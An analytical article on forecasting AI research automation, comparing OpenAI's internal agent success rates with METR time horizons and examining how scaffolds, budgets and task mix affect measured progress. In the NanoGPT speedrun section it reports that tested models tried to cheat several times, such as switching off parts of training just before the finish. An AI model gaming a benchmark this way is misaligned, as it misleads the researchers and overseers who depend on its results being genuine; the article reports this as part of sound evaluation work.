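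OpenAI warns that the success rates depend on what staff ask agents to do, which may have changed, as well as on the quality of its models. The rates understate the improvement if researchers hand over harder problems as agents get better, and overstate it if researchers learn to stop asking for things that agents get wrong. OpenAI's September post describes researchers delegating higher-level and longer tasks over time, so understatement seems more likely, but measuring its size would require a comparison with the task mix held fixed.

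### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google

Naam turns the company data into time horizons and compares them with the horizons that forecasters infer from benchmarks. Google DeepMind published a chart much like OpenAI's when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but covering only one period. From these charts, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusts the OpenAI figure upwards because some requests are ambiguous or impossible, and because agents sometimes fail when their tools fail.

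To infer horizons from benchmarks, he uses the rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. This gives about nine hours, 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon, and about six hours, 41 times as long as Google's. He estimates that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated by more than a hundredfold.

Part of the 33-fold gap comes from the conversion. The last 80% horizon METR measured in its older series was 3.1 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, only 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The agents OpenAI used in October were probably better than a model from April, so 12 is likely too low. But any higher figure depends on the index still predicting task length for models METR never measured.

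The benchmark times and the company times may also refer to different people. METR's horizons assume a skilled person who is new to the codebase, and Naam acknowledges that an expert might finish the same task up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates describe someone who already knows its code, a tenfold difference would turn the nine hours on METR's scale into a little under one hour on OpenAI's. The remaining gap would be a factor of about 3 at OpenAI and about 4 at Google. METR's maintainer was 16 times as fast as the contractor on one issue, and a difference that large would explain even more of the gap. OpenAI describes its times only as what "a human would take", so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gap this difference explains.

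### How success can double while the 80% horizon barely moves

Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. A rough calculation with METR's formula shows that this can be true even though success on long tasks at least doubled in OpenAI's figures.

In that formula, each doubling of task length lowers the logit of the success rate by a fixed amount, *b*. On a doubling scale, the midpoint of the two-to-four-hour range is 2.8 hours and the midpoint of the next range is 5.7 hours. These are exactly one doubling apart, so the two logits differ by *b*.

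- In March, success rates of 23% and 13% have logits of −1.21 and −1.90, so *b* is 0.69.
- In October, success rates of 46% and 35% have logits of −0.16 and −0.62, so *b* is 0.46.

The smaller *b* means a flatter curve, so success falls less steeply as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is 1.39/*b* doublings below the 50% horizon, which is two doublings in March and three in October. Extending each line to shorter tasks gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes in March and 133 minutes in October, a rise of 1.4 doublings. The flatter curve cancels one of those doublings at the 80% level, so the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16.

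The next table shows the same two curves as success rates. The bottom two rows are OpenAI's estimates, and the top two come from extending the curves.

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 81% |
| 1 hour | 46% | 63% |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Almost all the improvement is on long tasks. The October figure of 16 minutes matches Naam's but doesn't confirm it, because his includes an upward adjustment and this calculation doesn't.

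The 80% horizon in this calculation is very sensitive to the success rate on the longest tasks, because it extends a line from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If October's rate on the longest tasks were 36% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 13 minutes, the same as in March. At 34%, it would be 20 minutes. At 30%, the curve would not have flattened at all, and the horizon would be 36 minutes, nearly three times the March figure. The 50% horizon is much more reliable, because October's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was already close to 50%. It stays between about 130 and 145 minutes as the rate on the longest tasks varies from 30% to 36%.

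METR's benchmark has produced a similar pattern before. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that its 80% horizon was about the same as for older models. That gap was unusually wide, but Mythos Preview returned to the usual range, with a 50% horizon 5.6 times its 80% horizon. The flattening at OpenAI could also be temporary, or just noise in the estimates.

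There is also reason to expect a lasting ceiling on success rates in real work, because some requests, however short, are impossible as written or fail because a tool is broken. If this were true of 15% of requests, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. The logit of 94% is about 2.77, twice the logit of 80%, so the overall 80% horizon would be twice as many halvings below the agent's 50% horizon on possible requests. With October's slope, an agent whose 50% horizon on possible requests was two hours would have an overall 80% horizon of about two minutes, instead of 15. If 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon of any length.

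Naam adjusted for this and reports that the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But the uncertainty still makes the 80% horizon a poor way to compare work inside a company with a benchmark, because METR checks that its tasks work and that people can understand them, while a researcher in a hurry doesn't. A new colleague would also fail at a task if the instructions made no sense.

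### What is a 46% success rate worth?

OpenAI's staff value their agents highly despite these failures. When the company asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, it reports that the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

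Delegating research tasks to an agent saves time when the results are quick to check. If a task would take a researcher three hours, an agent completes it 46% of the time, and checking takes ten minutes, then delegating saves 73 minutes on average. The researcher loses only ten minutes when the agent fails, and can work on something else while it runs. The saving may disappear if failures are hard to spot. TechRadar reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

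So the right success rate to forecast depends on the milestone. For an assistant that people supervise, the 50% horizon is a reasonable guide to how useful it will be. Fully automated AI research needs either much higher reliability or agents that are good at catching each other's mistakes, because nobody is there to discard the failed attempts. Naam's choice of 80% is therefore fair as an objection to forecasts of full automation, but it understates how much agents already help.

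Falling demand for human help also suggests that agents do useful work inside OpenAI. Several teams have held office hours for researchers with failing experiments. OpenAI says that fewer people came in 2026, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also fell, and the company knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went instead. Counting posts doesn't require anyone to estimate how long a task would take a human or to judge an outcome. But these declines only show that agents are good at troubleshooting, which is closer to the top of the table above than the bottom.

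### The cost of a one per cent improvement

Company records mix easy requests with hard ones, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis. METR has tried a public test that is closer to open-ended research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, and they can change almost anything about the training method. Between May 2024 and the time of METR's study, 82 successive records cut the training time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to under two.

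The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used the speedrun to measure an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value at smaller budgets and the person at larger ones. Unlike a time horizon, this metric reflects how much progress the agent makes, not just whether it passes. It also expresses wages and the costs of running the agent and the experiments in the same currency.

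To estimate the cost of human labor, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours per 1% speed-up, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

METR then gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic up to $10,000 per run, starting from a record set in March 2026. The models' expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At METR's rate, a person with $10,000 would gain about 4%.

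The agents had a clear, timed goal, so unclear instructions can't explain the weak results. They seem to have run out of good ideas. The person who maintains the speedrun thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but found many of them unoriginal. He liked one low-level optimisation from GPT-5.5 and called most of the rest parameter tweaking. The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

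The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the agents, because they started after people had spent nearly two years finding the easy gains, whereas METR's estimate of the human cost draws on the whole history of the project. METR also stresses that the $2,500 figure is very uncertain. If a 1% gain at this stage really cost $5,000, a person with $10,000 would gain only 2%, not much more than Opus 4.8 did. The study also leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and everything newer, so the models it tested were old by the end of 2026.

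More importantly for forecasts, the agents worked alone. METR expects people who choose well when to use an agent to do better than either people or agents by themselves, but some of its earlier studies found that people with AI did worse than people without it. An expenditure horizon is therefore weak evidence of how much agents speed up a laboratory. It is more relevant to when a laboratory could do without its researchers.

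### How much later are the dates?

People who extend METR's trend can reply that a gap of constant size only delays the dates. Even Naam points out that a hundredfold gap is about seven doublings. His 33-fold gap is about five, which at 131 days per doubling delays every date by about 22 months.

Naam replies that the gap between the benchmark and real work is growing. OpenAI's data support him at an 80% success rate, but barely at 50%. In the calculation above, the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold in the seven months from March to October, doubling every five months. METR's trend since 2023 would give a 3.1-fold rise over the same period, so the 50% horizon on real work almost kept up with the benchmark. The 80% horizon rose only 1.3-fold, so the gap at that success rate more than doubled.

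The table converts these rates into dates for a project that takes a person a working month, or 167 hours. The dates are rough because they are based on four percentages from one company.

| Success rate | Horizon in October 2026 | Assumed doubling time | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 133 minutes | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 80% | 16 minutes | 5 months | August 2030 |
| 80% | 16 minutes | 19 months | early 2041 |

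The last row isn't a serious forecast, because a change of one percentage point in one of OpenAI's estimates would be enough to stop the 80% horizon growing, and agents would then never reach the threshold. The first row is more useful, and its date is about two years later than June 2027, the date a forecaster gets by extending METR's trend at 131 days per doubling. Most of that gap would disappear if OpenAI's times describe insiders who work ten times as fast as METR's professionals. A working month on METR's scale would then be about 17 hours on OpenAI's, and agents would reach it around the start of 2028.

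Kwa and colleagues found that AI improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, which also counts against a growing gap. But this doesn't rule out slower improvement on work that a person has to judge, where Naam and Lee expect the trouble.

METR's update of 20 November 2026 comes closer to measuring that kind of work. Kinniment and colleagues tested publicly available models on abilities relevant to AI research, and reported in their title that these abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. They asked models to design evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. They also had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people at this too, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor, one of the computer scientists behind CORE-Bench, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

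These results confirm that agents are worse at judgement than at coding, but forecasters can't yet use them to estimate a rate of improvement. If METR's staff find every evaluation useless, this year's models and last year's both score zero, even if one set was much closer to being useful. The expenditure horizon has only just risen above zero, with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. For now, the company success rates are the only measure of real research work with enough past data to extrapolate, and OpenAI's November series covers less than a year.

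## How much of a gain comes from the model and how much from the setup around it

OpenAI's internal success rates measure the model and its scaffold together. If the company updates both its model and Codex, the scaffold its researchers use, readers can't tell from a higher rate which update helped. Most benchmark records have the same problem. Several groups tried to separate the effects of the model and the scaffold in 2026, and their results differ widely. In one study the scaffold explained almost none of the variation in success, and in another it explained more than the model did.

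### Changing one thing at a time

To separate the two, researchers run every model in every scaffold, on the same tasks and with the same inference budget. The smallest version of this design has two models and two scaffolds. Suppose it gives these success rates:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 40% |
| New model | 50% | 70% |

The new agent's success rate is 40 points higher than the old one's. If a researcher swaps the model first, success rises from 30% to 50%, and swapping the scaffold then raises it to 70%, so each accounts for 20 points. If the researcher swaps the scaffold first, success rises from 30% to 40%, and swapping the model then raises it to 70%, so the scaffold accounts for 10 points and the model for 30. Neither order is more correct. The split depends on the order because the new scaffold adds 10 points to the old model but 20 to the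 new one. Statisticians call this 10-point difference the *interaction*. It appears only when the new model runs in the new scaffold, so neither accounts for it alone.

Averaging the two orders gives the model 25 points and the scaffold 15, but only by splitting the interaction equally between them. Knowing what will change next is more useful. If companies release new models and leave their scaffolds alone, only the gains within a scaffold (20 or 30 points here) might repeat. If they improve both together, the interaction will keep adding to the total.

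Some interactions appear only because researchers measure in percentage points, which compress differences near 0% and 100%. METR's formula avoids this problem by using log-odds. The new scaffold adds 0.44 log-odds to the old model and 0.85 to the new one, so this interaction is not just a result of using percentage points. If the new model had gone from 50% to 61%, the scaffold would have helped both models equally in log-odds.

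A leaderboard often has only two of the four results, the old model in the old scaffold and the new model in the new one. Those two results aren't enough to work out how much of the 40-point gain came from the model and how much came from the scaffold.

### One upgrade in three scaffolds

CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results, has been run with enough combinations of model and scaffold to show how much the scaffold affects the gain from one model generation to the next. The table shows how many of the 39 tasks each agent solved in the runs by Nadgir and colleagues.

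| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own (Claude Code or Codex CLI) | 35 | 36 | 37 |
| OpenCode | 32 | 32 | 33 |
| CORE-Agent | 32 | 39 | 20 |

Opus 4.6 solved seven more tasks than Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, one more in Claude Code and the same number in OpenCode. A forecaster who compared each model's best result, regardless of setup, would record a gain of four.

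In OpenCode, Opus 4.5 ran with extended reasoning and Opus 4.6 ran without it, which may have hidden a gain from the newer model. In CORE-Agent, both ran without it, so the seven-task gain is the best controlled of the three. The researchers ran each combination only once, so a difference of one task means little.

The logs help explain why GPT-5.4 did so badly in CORE-Agent. It had the same knowledge there as in Codex CLI but worked differently. It got its answer from an image of a chart in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Across the agents, reading a chart worked well after the code had run properly, but when agents did it because they had abandoned the original code, they were right only about half the time. Agents in CORE-Agent were also more likely to rewrite broken code from scratch, which succeeded 68% of the time. Fixing the actual fault succeeded 95% of the time, and agents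 in Codex CLI did this far more often.

A model can get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks in OpenCode and 32 in CORE-Agent, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. Opus 4.5 solved every task in at least one scaffold, and so did GPT-5.4. Nadgir and colleagues take this to mean that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve. Some of the difference must be luck, though, because a second run in the same scaffold would probably have solved a few of the tasks that the first run missed.

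### How large are scaffold effects elsewhere?

The largest collection of results comes from SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real bug reports. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 public entries without running any models. For models that appeared in several scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. The median gap between the best and worst model was 12.0 points for scaffolds that appeared with several models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate ranged from 34% to 63% across nine scaffolds.

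The two medians do not establish that scaffolds matter more than models, because teams chose which models and scaffolds to combine. A team that works hard on its scaffold probably also works hard on everything else. Teams also tend to try the best few models available at the time, which keeps the range of models narrow. When Liu and colleagues estimated one effect per scaffold and one per model from the 20 best-connected combinations, the order reversed, with model effects spanning 47.9 points and scaffold effects 37.6. That calculation is also fragile, because it fits 16 adjustable numbers to 20 scores.

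The entries date from 2023 to 2025, so the exact sizes of the effects are mostly of historical interest, but the interactions between scaffold and model are more useful. Liu and colleagues tested nine interactions and found six that chance was unlikely to explain. A scaffold called epam-ai-run solved 95 more issues than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4. Whether it did better than a third scaffold, Agentless, depended on whether the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. A forecaster therefore can't correct for the scaffold by subtracting a fixed number of points.

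In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a controlled experiment with five newer models in three scaffolds. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, takes one action, looks at the result and repeats. Another makes a complete plan before acting. The third divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. GAIA consists of questions for a general assistant, many of which require searching the web or reading files. Each combination of model and scaffold had three attempts at each of 139 questions, and Starace published his predictions beforehand.

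On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 56% of the time with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in how Anthropic's service returned web pages. When those attempts are counted as failures, the gap between Opus's best and worst scaffolds is 14 points, compared with 6 for GPT-5.5.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. That was true on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, again leaving out the faulty attempts. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. Perhaps the scaffold stops mattering only when the questions become easy for the model. Forecasters care most about tasks at the limit of what agents can do, so they can't count on the scaffold mattering less as models improve.

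ReAct's agents also had different tools. They steered a web browser page by page, while the other two scaffolds both had a search tool and a text editor. With Opus, those two scaffolds beat ReAct by similar amounts, so much of the 28 points may come from the tools. But they also have planning in common, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tools from that of planning. A larger budget doesn't seem to explain the gains, because on the harder questions ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt and the other scaffolds fewer than nine.

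*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller comparison of three models in the four scaffolds of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests. Changing the scaffold moved a model's average score by up to 0.267, and GPT-4o went from a tie with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to last place. The scaffold explained 2.9% of the variation in results and the model 0.8%. But each model attempted only 15 tasks in each scaffold, once each, so a difference of 0.267 amounts to four tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that scaffolds matter more than models, even on τ-bench.

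### Why do the estimates disagree?

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) report a result at the other extreme in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on scientific problems, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown chemicals. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone won't fix the agents' scientific reasoning.

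Ríos-García and colleagues compared only two scaffolds, both simple loops that leave nearly every decision to the model. The three models they tested, GPT-4o from 2024, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, differed much more. The choice of model was therefore almost bound to explain more of the variation in results than the choice of scaffold.

The two-by-two example shows how strongly this choice affects the answer. With the original numbers, the model accounts for 71% of the variation among the four results, the scaffold for 26% and the interaction for 3%. Suppose the old model is instead a closer predecessor that scores 45% in the old scaffold and 55% in the new one. The new scaffold still adds 10 points to the older model's score and 20 to the newer one's, but the model's share drops to 29% and the scaffold's rises to 64%, only because the two models' scores are closer.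 A share of variation is therefore a poor guide to how much of next year's progress will come from new models. Gains in points or log-odds are easier to apply to other comparisons.

The scaffold's importance also depends on how much of the work it does. In ComtradeBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, agents collect records from a data service that produces errors and duplicates. In the original scaffold, ordinary software retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. On one task, seven models submitted identical data and all got full marks for accuracy. When the models had to do those steps themselves, four still got full marks, GPT-4o scored 0.4 and the other two scored zero. A forecaster who tracked scores in the original scaffold would have seen no progress between model generations.

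Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, compared this problem across benchmarks. They estimated how closely two scaffolds agree about the relative strength of models, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a benchmark has many tasks, their measure is roughly

agreement = *V*ₘ / (*V*ₘ + *V*ᵢ)

Here *V*ₘ is the variance between models after averaging over scaffolds, and *V*ᵢ is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds better than others. Agreement was 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, which means *V*ᵢ is nearly six times *V*ₘ and a new scaffold could easily change which model looks best. On CORE-Bench, agreement was 0.85, so *V*ᵢ is less than a fifth of *V*ₘ. These estimates are rough because most of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, the plausible range runs from almost 0 to 0.58.

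Scaffolds agree best on CORE-Bench, even though GPT-5.4 solved 17 fewer tasks there after a change of scaffold. Both results can hold because they cover different ranges of models. Hardy and colleagues had results for 34 models, counting different reasoning settings separately, and *V*ₘ can be high across a group that large even if a few models work badly with a scaffold. Nadgir and colleagues compared three strong models near the top of the scale, where *V*ₘ is small. CORE-Bench can therefore be good for telling strong models from weak ones but bad for measuring a single upgrade between recent models, which is the measurement needed to forecast the next few years.

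Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding even an unlimited number of tasks to a benchmark would raise the reliability of its ranking of models by at most 0.10. Running more tasks in one scaffold gives a more precise score for that combination of model and scaffold, but learning about the model itself requires testing it in more scaffolds.

### Models and scaffolds made for each other

Even the full design assumes that researchers can move a model from one scaffold to another without changing anything else. That was easier when a scaffold was a generic loop. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised these two scaffolds for their own model families. A company can also train a model to use its scaffold's particular tools and instructions.

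Suppose a company trains its next model inside its own scaffold, and the success rate rises from 50% to 70% in that scaffold but only from 50% to 55% in a neutral one. Only the model has changed, so by the strict definition all 20 points are a generation-linked gain in the company's scaffold. But 15 of them depend on the fit between the model and that scaffold. The 20-point gain is the right number for predicting what the company can do with its own agents, but it would exaggerate how much the model has improved at unfamiliar work in unfamiliar software.

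The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts an agent into unfamiliar games without instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and its successor, Opus 5, scored 30.2% in July 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, attributes the jump to better logical reasoning. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material available to the model as it works.

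A chart of the best scores would rise from 30% in July to almost 100% in September. About 32 of those 70 points separate Astra's standard score from Opus 5's, and about 37 come from changing Astra's scaffold. This split depends on the order in which the model and scaffold are changed, because it leaves out how Opus 5 would score with similar features designed by Anthropic. The foundation uses Astra's standard score of 62.7% to compare it with other models, which seems right for a trend in models. The 99.9% score is a reasonable measure of what an agent could do in September 2026.

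A model doesn't always do better in a scaffold it was made for. Opus 4.6, for example, did better in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code. A scaffold that a company builds for customers who watch and correct the agent may not be the best one when the agent works alone.

### The budget as a separate cause

A larger inference budget can raise an agent's score even if the model and scaffold stay the same. METR (2026), a survey of ways to measure agents, therefore treats the score as a curve that rises with the budget. Evaluators usually report one point on the curve, either at a fixed budget or where increasing the budget stops helping much.

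RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, is an early example of why the budget matters. In the 2024 study, agents did better than human experts when both had little time, but the experts did better when both had more, because the agents' scores levelled off sooner. A forecaster who looked only at short attempts would have overestimated how close AI was to doing research.

Newer models seem to make better use of large computing budgets. In tests of hacking ability, the UK's AI Security Institute found that more computing helped both older and newer models, but newer ones kept improving at budgets where older ones gained little. It later ran similar tests in other areas, including software engineering and mathematics. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that success rates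 across seven benchmarks rose by as much as 25% with larger budgets. Agents also needed more tokens for tasks that would take a human expert longer.

That last finding complicates forecasts of long projects. If a month-long task needs far more tokens than an hour-long one, a fixed token limit will stop agents on the longest tasks first, and the measured horizon will level off even while models keep improving. But if the budget grows with each new model, part of the trend will come from increased spending.

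A new model could improve on an old one by reaching the same scores for less money, in which case a richer user of the old model could have matched it, or by reaching scores the old model couldn't reach at any price. METR quotes research by McFadyen and colleagues, who found that gains between generations came mainly from solving more tasks, more reliably, and less from efficiency. Folkerts and colleagues, studying simulated cyber attacks, thought both were happening. If McFadyen and colleagues are right, a large part of measured progress would remain in a comparison at equal budgets. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly reports that models trained with more computing score higher at any inference budget. A model trained with a tenth as much computing needs about 25 times as much at inference to make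 up for it.

Extra attempts also help less when nobody can tell which one succeeded. METR cites an old case in which a system called AlphaCode solved close to 0% of programming problems with one attempt, over 15% with a thousand and over 30% with a million. In areas without automatic checks, Brown and colleagues found that common ways of picking the best attempt stop improving after a few hundred attempts. Many research questions have no quick check, so the gains that extra spending brings on benchmarks may overstate what the same spending would achieve in research.

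Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, points out that rising costs could also make the horizon trend misleading. If the cost of a run grows as fast as the time horizon, AI stays equally competitive with people on the longest tasks it can do. If the cost grows faster, AI becomes less competitive on those tasks even as the horizon lengthens. Ord compares this to Formula 1, which shows what is possible rather than what is practical. Suppose the horizon doubles every 131 days and the cost of a run doubles every 100 days. After a year, the horizon is 6.9 times as long and a run costs 12.6 times as much, so each hour of human work that the agent replaces costs 1.8 times as much as before.

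A forecast of when AI could do a month of research might not need to include cost for a while, since a company would pay a lot for the first demonstration. But cost has to be included when forecasting when AI will do most of a company's research, because the company has to pay for thousands of such projects. The price of any given level of performance falls quickly, so an expensive demonstration might become affordable within a year or two. In that case, cost would delay the second milestone after the first rather than rule it out.

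### Are METR's scaffolds holding its horizons down?

METR mostly uses its own general-purpose scaffolds, so its series would underestimate current agents if Claude Code and Codex were much better. In February 2026, METR ran Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, METR's more elaborate scaffold.

The company scaffolds did no better. When METR resampled its data, Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex gave GPT-5 a longer horizon than Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have been worse, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had shown no major improvement either.

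METR also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens. Raising its limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the horizon. This conflicts with AISI's results less than it seems to, because 8 million was already a generous limit. In one analysis, AISI capped agents at 2.5 million tokens because without the cap they succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

Some failures were typical of scaffolds built for use with a person. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, although there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its plan to the end, realised the solution was poor and submitted it anyway. METR thinks better instructions might help moderately. It didn't test GPT-5-Codex, the version of GPT-5 intended for Codex, but doubts that using it would more than double the horizon.

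This comparison is reassuring about METR's series. A scaffold that helped as much as Starace's best one helped Opus 4.7 would add about 1.4 to the log-odds of success. With the slope METR measured for Opus 4.5, that would lengthen the horizon more than tenfold, or by about 15 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. METR is very unlikely to have missed an effect that large. It could easily have missed a 20% or 30% difference in the horizon, but that would move a forecast by less than two months.

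The result may not hold for later models, which companies could have tailored more closely to their own scaffolds. METR planned to repeat the comparison from time to time, but by mid-November 2026 it had not posted a newer one in *Notes*, its list of smaller research updates.

### What this does to the dates

A forecaster can track new models in one fixed scaffold or track each model in the best scaffold found for it. The fixed-scaffold series comes closer to measuring the gain linked to new model generations, but it understates the ability of any new model that works poorly in that scaffold, as GPT-5.4 did in CORE-Agent. The best-scaffold series is closer to what the milestones require, because a company that wants to automate research will use whatever works. But the effort put into scaffolds varies from model to model. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning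 scaffolds for two of the models in its original study and less on the others.

One solution is to forecast the two separately. In 2025, Pimpale and colleagues made one forecast for agents with little tuning and another for agents with a lot. Starace reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little tuning and 62.2% with a lot. Liu and colleagues found nearly the same range for that model, though probably because both analyses used some of the same leaderboard entries.

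By the end of 2025, the best entries that Liu and colleagues analysed had reached 79.2%. Newer models and newer scaffolds together had therefore raised the scores of well-tuned agents by 17 points, while tuning alone had made a difference of 29 points for one older model. Tuning also made the larger difference in log-odds (1.2 against 0.8), so the gap isn't only due to scores getting close to 100%. Faulty or extremely hard tasks may have held the leaders back, since the top ten entries all failed on the same 51 of the 500 issues. Still, anyone who drew a trend line from a poorly tuned agent to a well-tuned one would have mistaken more than a year's worth of gains from tuning for progress in models.

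How much the scaffold and budget shift a forecast date depends on whether they gave a single boost or kept improving throughout. A single boost that doubled every horizon would move each date earlier by only one doubling time, or a little over four months if horizons double every 131 days.

Steady improvement in scaffolds and budgets is harder to correct for because it is part of the trend's slope. Suppose that a third of the growth in METR's horizons since 2023, measured in doublings, came from better scaffolds and larger budgets. New models alone would then have doubled the horizon every 196 days instead of every 131. If scaffolds and budgets stopped improving after Opus 4.6, agents would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in February 2028 instead of June 2027. If the share were a tenth instead of a third, the date would be August 2027.

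METR's comparison suggests that the scaffold accounts for little of the setup's share of the gain, at least for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Results from many different models in simple loops like ReAct also make it unlikely that clever scaffolds produced most of the growth. The effect of the token budget is less certain. METR raises its limits until more tokens stop helping, and that point comes later for newer models, so some of the measured growth probably reflects increased spending.

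Rerunning older models with current scaffolds and budgets would give a direct estimate of how much of a newer model's lead comes from the model itself. It would fill in the missing results of the two-by-two table for each pair of generations, and it would cost less than testing new models because older ones stop producing useful ideas sooner. Outsiders can do this only while companies still offer the older models.

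## How much of a gain comes from the choice of tasks

Rerunning old models with current scaffolds and budgets gives a fair comparison only if both generations attempt the same tasks. Often the tasks differ, because benchmark designers add harder ones and drop faulty ones, and people ask better agents to do different things. The overall success rate can then rise a lot even if the agents improve only a little.

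Suppose an evaluator runs equal numbers of short and long tasks one year, and the next year four-fifths of the tasks are short.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Success on short tasks | 80% | 85% |
| Success on long tasks | 20% | 30% |
| Share of tasks that are short | 50% | 80% |
| Overall success | 50% | 74% |

The overall rate rises by 24 points. With the original mix, the second-year agent would have scored 57.5%, so only 7.5 of those points come from a better agent. The other 16.5 come from the larger share of short, easy tasks. The overall rate could rise even if the agent got worse. If success had fallen to 78% on short tasks and 18% on long ones, the second-year figure would have been 66%, up from 50% in the first year.

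### Holding the mix fixed

Statisticians correct for this by *reweighting*. They sort the tasks into categories, calculate a success rate for each, and average those rates with the same weights in both periods. If *w* and *s* are a category's old share and success rate, and *w*′ and *s*′ are the new ones, then

change in overall rate = Σ *w* · (*s*′ − *s*) + Σ (*w*′ − *w*) · *s*′

Each sum runs over all the categories. The first is the agent's improvement on the old mix of tasks (7.5 points here), and the second is the effect of changing the mix (16.5 points). The agent's improvement falls to 6 points if it is measured on the new mix, because the agent improved most on long tasks and the new mix contains few of them. The most useful weights are each category's share of the work a forecaster cares about. For someone interested only in long projects, the gain would be 10 points.

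Reweighting works only if the tasks in each category are comparable across the two periods. If the "short" tasks became easier, the method would count that as an improvement in the agent. OpenAI's records have this problem, since staff may delegate different work within each length group as agents improve. Reweighting also can't make up for a category that has no tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that METR rated none of its original research and engineering tasks above 8 out of 16 for messiness, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

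METR's time horizon solves part of the problem, because it predicts success separately for each task length. Adding more short tasks shouldn't change the prediction for long ones if the fitted curve has the right shape. But two tasks that each take a person four hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, so the horizon still depends on which four-hour tasks METR included.

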